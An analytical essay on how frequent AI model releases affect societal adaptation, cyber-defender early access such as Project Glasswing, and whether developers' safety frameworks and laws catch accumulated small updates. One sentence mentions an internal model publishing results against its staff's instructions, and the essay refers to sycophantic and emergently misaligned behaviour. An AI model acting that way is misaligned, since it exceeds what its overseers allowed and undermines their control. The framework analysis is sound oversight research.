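Frequent releases help society adapt only if people outside the companies use the time between them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. People can do this by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage. For cyberattacks, that could mean prosecuting attackers, patching the software they target, and restoring systems from backups.

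By this definition, people can adopt AI without adapting to it. A bank that lets an AI agent read its email may save work but also create a new security weakness. Adoption still matters, because people who never use a system learn little from its release.

### Developers switch within weeks

Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway through which software teams send requests to many companies' AI models. Its report for November 2026 found that a typical model reaches peak use within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. Three in four teams switch models within a month of a model's peak, according to Clubic. More than half of requests now go to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten.

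These figures roughly agree if the six weeks run from launch. A model that loses three quarters of its teams in the 30 days after its peak loses half of them in the first 15. If the peak comes four weeks after launch, use has halved by about week six. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship every six to eight weeks in 2026, so a model's use halves at around the time its maker replaces it.

The data come from one vendor's customers, who can switch models unusually easily. Clubic points out that easy switching is the gateway's main attraction, so frequent switching there is unsurprising. A team connected to the gateway can often change models by editing a setting, but a hospital that has tested one model on its own records and trained its staff to use it can't switch that easily.

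Many of the switches were also to cheaper models. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Claude Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and that nine in ten teams using it cut back. More of these teams moved to Claude Opus 5, which costs roughly half as much, than to any other model. Old models can also stay in use. 20% of paying teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, a year later.

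Testing a new model takes a customer about the same amount of work whether the model is slightly better or much better, so staying informed takes more work when releases are more frequent. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC, quotes technology executives on "model fatigue". Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the AI startup Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to evaluate ten models for a task, it might end up testing five, and that releases had become so strong that people could hardly tell what counted as a leap. Customers in this position may switch models quickly without learning much about the new one.

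### Firms adopt at their own pace

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms did between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighting firms by number of employees. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), written for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that the rate was 22% by the end of July. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau changed its question that month from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function.

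The share of firms using AI rose four points in about seven months, while OpenAI and Anthropic released nine flagships. That was about as much as firms had predicted in the winter survey, when 22% expected to be using AI within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found the same pattern a year earlier, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI and adoption by the end of June 2025 roughly matched those plans. Firms seem to adopt AI according to plans that new models seldom change.

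AI use depends more on a firm's size than on the timing of model releases. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Many firms that use AI also do little with it. Tran cites a February Census survey in which about half of the firms using AI appeared not to use it for any specified task.

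*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Although 80% of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The respondents are far from typical, since they include many top executives and almost nine in ten work for organisations that use AI regularly.

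Regional surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York are the best evidence that institutions are moving faster. According to results quoted by Human Progress, more than 60% of the region's service firms used AI in August 2026, up from 40% in 2025. Firms most often adjusted by retraining staff, which is closer to adaptation than buying a subscription is. However, use was concentrated among a small share of workers in each firm. The New York Fed found that cost was the least common reason for not adopting AI. Among firms that had not adopted it, more than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills.

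Releasing another model three weeks later does little to remove those obstacles, except perhaps inaccuracy. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, found that most firms without AI said it did not apply to their operations.

These surveys record who uses AI but don't show whether anyone is better protected from its misuse. The best records on protection come from cybersecurity.

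### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing. The project's launch partners and more than 40 other organisations received access, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said that capabilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that it wanted to put them to defensive use first.

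Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded security flaws at 21 notable participating organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The true figures are probably higher, because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

A better model or a bigger budget could explain the increase. If a company spends 3.6 times as much on searching with an older model, and each dollar finds as many flaws as before, its count also rises by about 262%. The credits alone would come to $2 million each if about 50 organisations shared them equally, and OpenAI was subsidising similar work. Each extra dollar probably finds fewer flaws than the last, so the budget would have to be more than 3.6 times as large to explain the May figure on its own. Telling the two explanations apart would require running an old model and a new one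 on the same code with the same budget.

The program curl, where Mythos Preview found only one minor new flaw, came closest to such a comparison. That result can be read as a success for iterative deployment, because the maintainers had used each generation of tools as it arrived, leaving little for a much stronger model to find. Few projects have been as diligent. The security company Palo Alto Networks says frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing there in under three weeks.

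Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

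The backlog had grown by about September. According to the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its disclosure ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and another 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Between late May and September, maintainers received at least 700 more reports and completed about 105 fixes, roughly one a day. At that rate, they would need nearly six years to clear the outstanding reports.

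That estimate is probably too gloomy. The ledger covers open-source projects, includes only fixes that Anthropic knows about, and leaves out what partners repaired in their own products. Maintainers may also reasonably leave minor flaws for later. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the lack of patches strange, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that the Mythos models find flaws better than others do. His doubts about the data are fair, but one would expect a low repair rate if volunteers maintain much of the software and the number of reports multiplies within weeks.

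OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, opens access in tiers. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI at first reserved the most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under controlled conditions. The company doesn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it aims to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. In June it released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders and started a programme called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. In August it extended access through security vendors, on the grounds that AI was changing cybersecurity "faster than most organizations can respond" (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). This is in tension with OpenAI's argument that its releases leave time to respond.

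### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Releasing a model to attackers and defenders at the same time may leave defenders no safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical game. An AI lab first decides how many weeks to give only the defender access to a new model. An attacker and the defender then race over a few software flaws, each taking one action per week.

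The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch on another 11% or so of systems each week, so full protection takes nine weeks. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week until users have installed the patch. The attacker can also study a published patch to work out the flaw it repairs. Each step, apart from shipping, succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the AI model in use.

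Landolt and colleagues estimated these probabilities for five models. With GPT-4o, the chance of finding the flaw in a given week is 7%, and the chance of turning it into an exploit is 4%. With Mythos Preview these rise to 31% and 26%. The chance of writing a patch rises from 9% to 31%, and of testing it from 12% to 37%. A step with weekly probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the attacker's average time to a working exploit is

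1/κ(find) + 1/κ(exploit),

and the defender's average time to a shipped patch is

1/κ(find) + 1/κ(patch) + 1/κ(test) + 1.

Applying these formulas to the estimates gives the following times for a single flaw when both sides use the same model and the attacker has no patch to study:

| Model both sides use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
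| o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's disadvantage to having more steps to complete. In the table, however, the defender ships first on average with the two oldest models, which suggests that the type of progress matters too. Across the five models, the chance of writing an exploit rises 6.5-fold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rise a little more than threefold. Installation still takes nine weeks as the models improve.

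The solved game gives the defender a welfare score. A score of −1 is roughly the damage from one week of attacks on an unpatched flaw, and the defender's actions also lower the score slightly. If both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the score barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the score improves to −9.47. The paper's main result is that defenders benefit from the gap between their model and the attacker's, and hardly at all from a better model that both sides have. The gap helps because, as the table shows, the defender then ships a patch after 10.2 weeks on average and the attacker has an exploit after 11.7, so the defender goes from about three weeks behind to a week and a half ahead.

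For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the paper finds that the lab's best choice is to give only the defender access for 24 weeks. This improves the defender's score by 3.48 compared with immediate public release. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't have this benefit because it gives the defender no lead. The paper compares its result with Mozilla's experience. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

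The benefit of giving defenders a head start also depends on the size of the step. In simulations with one flaw, a head start prevented 23% of attacks for the step to Mythos Preview but 14% for the ordinary step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. For the smaller step, releasing the model to everyone at once worked better in a fifth of the simulations. A head start therefore helps defenders less when a company makes frequent, small releases, though each release also helps attackers less.

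Several of the game's assumptions make the 168 days a rough estimate. Landolt and colleagues got the probabilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate them from benchmark results rather than observed attacks. The five sets of estimates probably share the model's errors, so the differences between them understate the uncertainty. The length of the head start also depends on how much the lab loses for each week of delay, for which there is no public data. The researchers chose a loss from the range in which a limited head start is the best choice, and a higher loss would shorten the head start.

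The game also leaves out other companies, so its attacker stays on the older model for as long as the lab wishes. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also ahead of the trend in hacking, went on public sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so part of the gap may have closed by then.

The game's most important simplification for Glasswing may be the number of flaws. It has at most three, and one defender who works on them every week and can see what the attacker is doing. Open-source maintainers have thousands of reports and little idea which ones attackers are pursuing. However, the researchers found that the chances of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than any other ability. That agrees with Anthropic's account of where the delays are, and it suggests that help with repairs would do more good than finding even more flaws.

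### How long a head start lasts

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She argues that the first company to reach a new capability needs enormous resources but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so trying to stop the spread for good would fail or require very intrusive controls. Governments and companies can still expect a delay, and she wants them to use it to prepare.

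Defenders' time to prepare ends, at the latest, when open-weight models catch up, because anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Consistent with that estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched in July a score that OpenAI had passed in early March. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the gap had widened again. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% on a popular ranking in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These percentages compare ratings and don't convert directly into months.

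Four months is 122 days, 46 fewer than the game's recommended 168. The four months ended in early August if counted from 7 April, when Glasswing began, or in early October if counted from 9 June, when Anthropic first sold a model of that class. At the game's average times, even a defender who started on 7 April would take ten weeks to ship a patch and nineteen weeks in total to finish installing it, which runs into the second half of August. A typical flaw would therefore still be open on some machines in early August.

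Small public releases help people follow AI progress, but a large jump can give defenders more time before open-weight models catch up, provided the developer reserves access for defenders. If open-weight models stay four months behind the ordinary trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend in hacking, they would take about eleven months to match it. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, the range is seven to seventeen months. These figures assume that open-weight developers neither copy the advance nor train on the restricted model's outputs, and that attackers can't buy equal ability elsewhere. A model exactly on trend would give defenders only four months.

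Release cadence isn't part of this calculation. A given capability reaches open-weight models about four months after it reaches the frontier, whether a company releases a model every 18 days or every 73. Frequent releases could give defenders more useful time in those four months if each one showed them what to prepare for, as apparently happened with curl. They could also leave less useful time if maintainers had to start on new findings before finishing the old ones.

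How much the buffer helps also depends on who gets access. Glasswing's partners include some of the best-staffed security teams in the world, but many of the organisations left exposed have no such team. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Six months is longer than the open-weight lag, so by the end of the programme attackers may be able to download models as capable as those it offered at the start.

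## Safety frameworks and laws faced with small updates

Outsiders can prepare for a new model only if someone has tested what it can do. A full safety assessment takes specialists and time, so developers' safety frameworks set triggers, which are the conditions that require a new or updated model to be assessed. Many triggers depend on how much a model has changed. A developer that releases many small updates might never meet such a trigger, even if the updates add up to a large change.

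### Compute, months and judgement

Early frameworks used numerical triggers for assessing models. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively if it had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result doubles effective compute. Anthropic counted fine-tuning in calendar months because it had no better measure of its effect. The trigger last appeared in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes it in a comparison of successive versions of twelve developers' published frameworks.

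OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Zhu reports that the Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems quarterly, and sooner if performance had risen sixfold, until it dropped this rule in July 2026.

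The current frameworks rely mostly on judgement:

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | A report on all public models every three to six months, plus an extra analysis of any "significantly more capable" model (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Doubling of effective compute | Every flagship planned for release, plus updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability (version 2, 15 April 2025) |
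| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Every new flagship, plus later versions with a material gain in performance (version 3.0, 22 September 2025; revised as 3.1 on 17 April 2026) |

These were the latest versions in Zhu's collection in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to match its practices to new laws, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to revise its rules.

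A numerical trigger has weaknesses too. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so it can miss large changes in behaviour. The experiments on emergent misalignment changed GPT-4o's behaviour broadly with 6,000 training examples, which add almost nothing to its compute. OpenAI's current framework is even more permissive about small changes. According to Zhu, it has a footnote under which versions fine-tuned or distilled (trained on a larger model's outputs) from a model below OpenAI's "High" risk level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's list of changes did not mention the footnote. The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, so the sycophantic update to GPT-4o would not have met any of these triggers.

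### Five updates below the trigger

The old fourfold trigger makes the accumulation problem easy to calculate. As an illustration, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes effective compute growing ninefold in a year. If a company improves at that pace and releases a flagship every 54 days, as OpenAI did in 2026, each release has 9^(54/365) ≈ 1.38 times the effective compute of the one before. Five releases after a full assessment, the position is as follows:

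| Update | Days since full assessment | Compared with last release | Compared with last assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1.38× | 1.38× |
| 2 | 108 | 1.38× | 1.92× |
| 3 | 162 | 1.38× | 2.65× |
| 4 | 216 | 1.38× | 3.67× |
| 5 | 270 | 1.38× | 5.08× |

If the company compares each model with the last release, the result never reaches the trigger of 4, however many updates it releases. If it compares each model with the last one it fully assessed, the fifth update passes the trigger. Anthropic's old policy compared each model with the last comprehensively assessed one, so it did not have this gap. Its six-month condition would also have required an assessment by the fourth update.

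The better baseline limits how far a model can drift without an assessment, but in the example, customers would already be using a model with 3.67 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one. A company could reduce that gap by lowering the trigger to 2, which would require an assessment at every third release.

The choice of baseline matters more when judgement replaces numbers. The typical step between record-setting models, about 2 ECI points, is smaller than the uncertainty in most scores. An assessor who compares each model with its predecessor could honestly report five times in a row that nothing material had changed. The five steps would add about 10 points, or more than eight months of progress at the usual pace.

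Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) object to reactive rules in general in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents over decades, as those industries did, because some harms could be irreversible and capabilities may improve unpredictably before adequate safeguards exist. They want thresholds to include safety margins and developers to specify their safeguards in advance. Their argument counts against rules that take effect only after someone notices a jump, because by then the model exists and staff may already be using it.

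### Where Anthropic's current baseline lies

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company offers to the public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

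That comparison includes models analysed only in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model. If each new card analyses the relevant risks, the next model needs to be compared only with the last one, and the extra analysis may never become due. A short analysis resets the baseline just as a long one does. The regular Risk Report prevents this from continuing indefinitely because it is due at set intervals. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of one flagship about every 40 days, four or five could come out in a six-month interval before the next report covered them together.

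Anthropic applies a narrower test to models that only its staff use. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if its risks from sabotage by the model, or from automated AI research, significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. The test covers at least the models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks.

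The date of that determination can affect whether a developer publishes on time, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model 42 days after staff began using an early version on 24 February. If the July wording had applied and Anthropic had decided on the first day that the model met the condition, it would have had to publish by 26 March, twelve days before it announced the model. If it had taken two weeks to decide, the announcement would have been on time.

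*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, another gap that affected Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect the day staff began using the model, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but its framework did not oblige it to withhold Mythos Preview.

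### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

A threshold based on what a model can do avoids the accumulation problem if the developer tests every release against it, because it applies whether the model reached a dangerous ability in one step or twenty. OpenAI's cyber levels work this way. A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

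A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write programs that exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, making it the first OpenAI launch in that category. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, 208 days after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model.

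OpenAI released three other flagships between GPT-5.3 Codex and Astra. On the ECI, the four steps from GPT-5.3 Codex to Astra were about 0.3, 2.2, 2.4 and 6 points. That is a gain of nearly 11 points in seven months, which would have taken more than nine months at the trend's pace. The official level changed suddenly, but the general ability behind it rose in mostly small steps. OpenAI responded by limiting access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

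Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High threshold, and that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The same model could therefore require special safeguards at one company and none at another.

### A speed threshold that fast releases could never meet

The companies also have thresholds for how fast AI progresses, because AI that automates its own research could speed up every other risk. OpenAI's threshold describes a model that produces "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, but gives the one from o1 to o3 as an example and says a fivefold speed-up would cut the time to four weeks.

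That is a small generation, less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ECI. At the pace of Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, it would take about six weeks, not far from OpenAI's four weeks. However, a single step does not establish a pace that lasts for months.

Anterola and colleagues wanted one threshold that the companies could share. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, amounts to 12 extra months. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, also 12 extra. They therefore proposed a threshold of five times the trend for at least three months. If *C* is a model's score, *t* its release date and *r₀* the slope of the trend in a fixed earlier period, the rate of improvement of a company's latest model *n* is

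*rₙ* = (*Cₙ* − *Cₙ₋₁*) / (*tₙ* − *tₙ₋₁*),

and the model crosses the threshold if *rₙ*/*r₀* ≥ 5 and *tₙ* − *tₙ₋₁* ≥ 3 months.

The second condition is not met when releases come quickly. In 2026, OpenAI's longest interval between flagship releases was 77 days, and Anthropic's, up to September, was 73. Neither company could have crossed this threshold, even if its models had improved at fifty times the trend. A company could stay below it permanently by releasing a slightly better model every two months.

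Anterola and colleagues recognised the problem and offered a repair. Instead of the previous model, the calculation uses an earlier one, *k* releases back:

*rₙ,ₖ* = (*Cₙ* − *Cₙ₋ₖ*) / (*tₙ* − *tₙ₋ₖ*),

with the same two conditions. If progress isn't slowing down, it is enough to use the most recent model that is at least three months old. This is the same remedy as comparing an update with the last full assessment, since both measure the total change over a period that the developer cannot shorten by releasing more often.

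The repaired rule was applied to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older, so the comparison was with Opus 4.5, which was 134 days older. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161, a gain of 16 points, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 alone gives 3.3 times the trend. Crossing the threshold would have required a gain of about 30 points over the 134 days.

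The same rule gives a lower result for OpenAI. The rule requires comparing Astra with GPT-5.5, which was released 133 days earlier. Astra scored about 8.3 ECI points higher, a rate of about 23 points a year. OpenAI's models improved by about 15 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo and o1, so Astra's pace was about one and a half times that rate.

Frequent releases make the repaired test more precise. Mythos Preview's comparison had to cover 134 days because no Claude flagship came out close to three months before it. With a release every 18 days, the comparison would never need to cover much more than three months, so averaging would be less likely to hide a short burst of progress.

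Even so, the threshold is too high to detect the jumps people have argued about. A company must gain twelve extra months of progress within three months to cross it, while Mythos Preview was 5.1 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. The rule also works only in retrospect, since the model it flags was built before that model could help with research. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for every company to accept the rule as a minimum. They also warn that companies could delay a release to stay below the threshold, and that outside auditors may need to see when a model was ready.

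The baseline must also stay fixed. If a company keeps updating the "normal" rate to include recent years, progress can accelerate steadily without ever breaking the trend. Two companies have moved in that direction. One is Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its framework referred to progress accelerating substantially "(e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Zhu notes that Google announced it had "sharpened" its definitions.

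Anthropic changed the wording of its test between April and July 2026. Under version 3.2, the test was whether progress was twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice the fastest pace observed without such help over at least three model generations. If the expected pace is 14 points a year and human researchers once sustained 20 for three generations, the bar rises from 28 points a year to 40. A company that attributes each acceleration to its human researchers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could raise the bar again each time an acceleration lasted three generations.

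### Modified models and internal use in law

Three laws or codes now require something like these frameworks, and they treat updates differently.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to start a year later. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories whose models pose systemic risks must report on a model before putting it on the EU market. They must update the report when they have reason to think its case for safety no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, training compute or stage of development.

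The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model's life, so the developer can't avoid these duties by giving the model a new version number. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Act covers internal use less clearly. Its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and it exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside these duties until the company prepares to sell it or a successor.

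California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. They choose the baseline for measuring changes themselves, but readers can check whether it is the last release or the last report. The law defines a frontier model by the total computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, so small updates do accumulate for that purpose.

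Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal deployment. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This duty does not depend on a release, so it would apply to a model like the one OpenAI's staff were using when the model published their results against instructions. The framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 already gave more attention to the risks of internal use than its predecessor. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised it for covering misaligned behaviour during internal use, but called the proposed safeguards inadequate.

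New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November 2026. Like SB 53, the act concerns catastrophes, which Anterola and colleagues describe as events causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the act as building on California's law, so it probably treats modified models and internal use similarly.

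Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so the wording of the frameworks matters. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments so vague that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them. Anthropic's framework scored highest on their criteria, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that promises to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute can be shown to have broken its promise, but one that promises to test after a significant increase can argue that the increase wasn't significant.

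Companies also change the frameworks themselves in small steps. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain material changes within 30 days, and the EU Code requires them to explain revisions to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu examined 392 material changes that came with some explanation from the developer, and found that the explanations failed to identify 64% of the changes clearly and didn't mention 30% at all. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently.

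One unexplained change came in April 2026, when Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 and altered which models an internal model must be compared with to decide whether a Risk Report has to cover it. Neither summary mentioned this, and readers could find it only in the marked-up copy of the full text.
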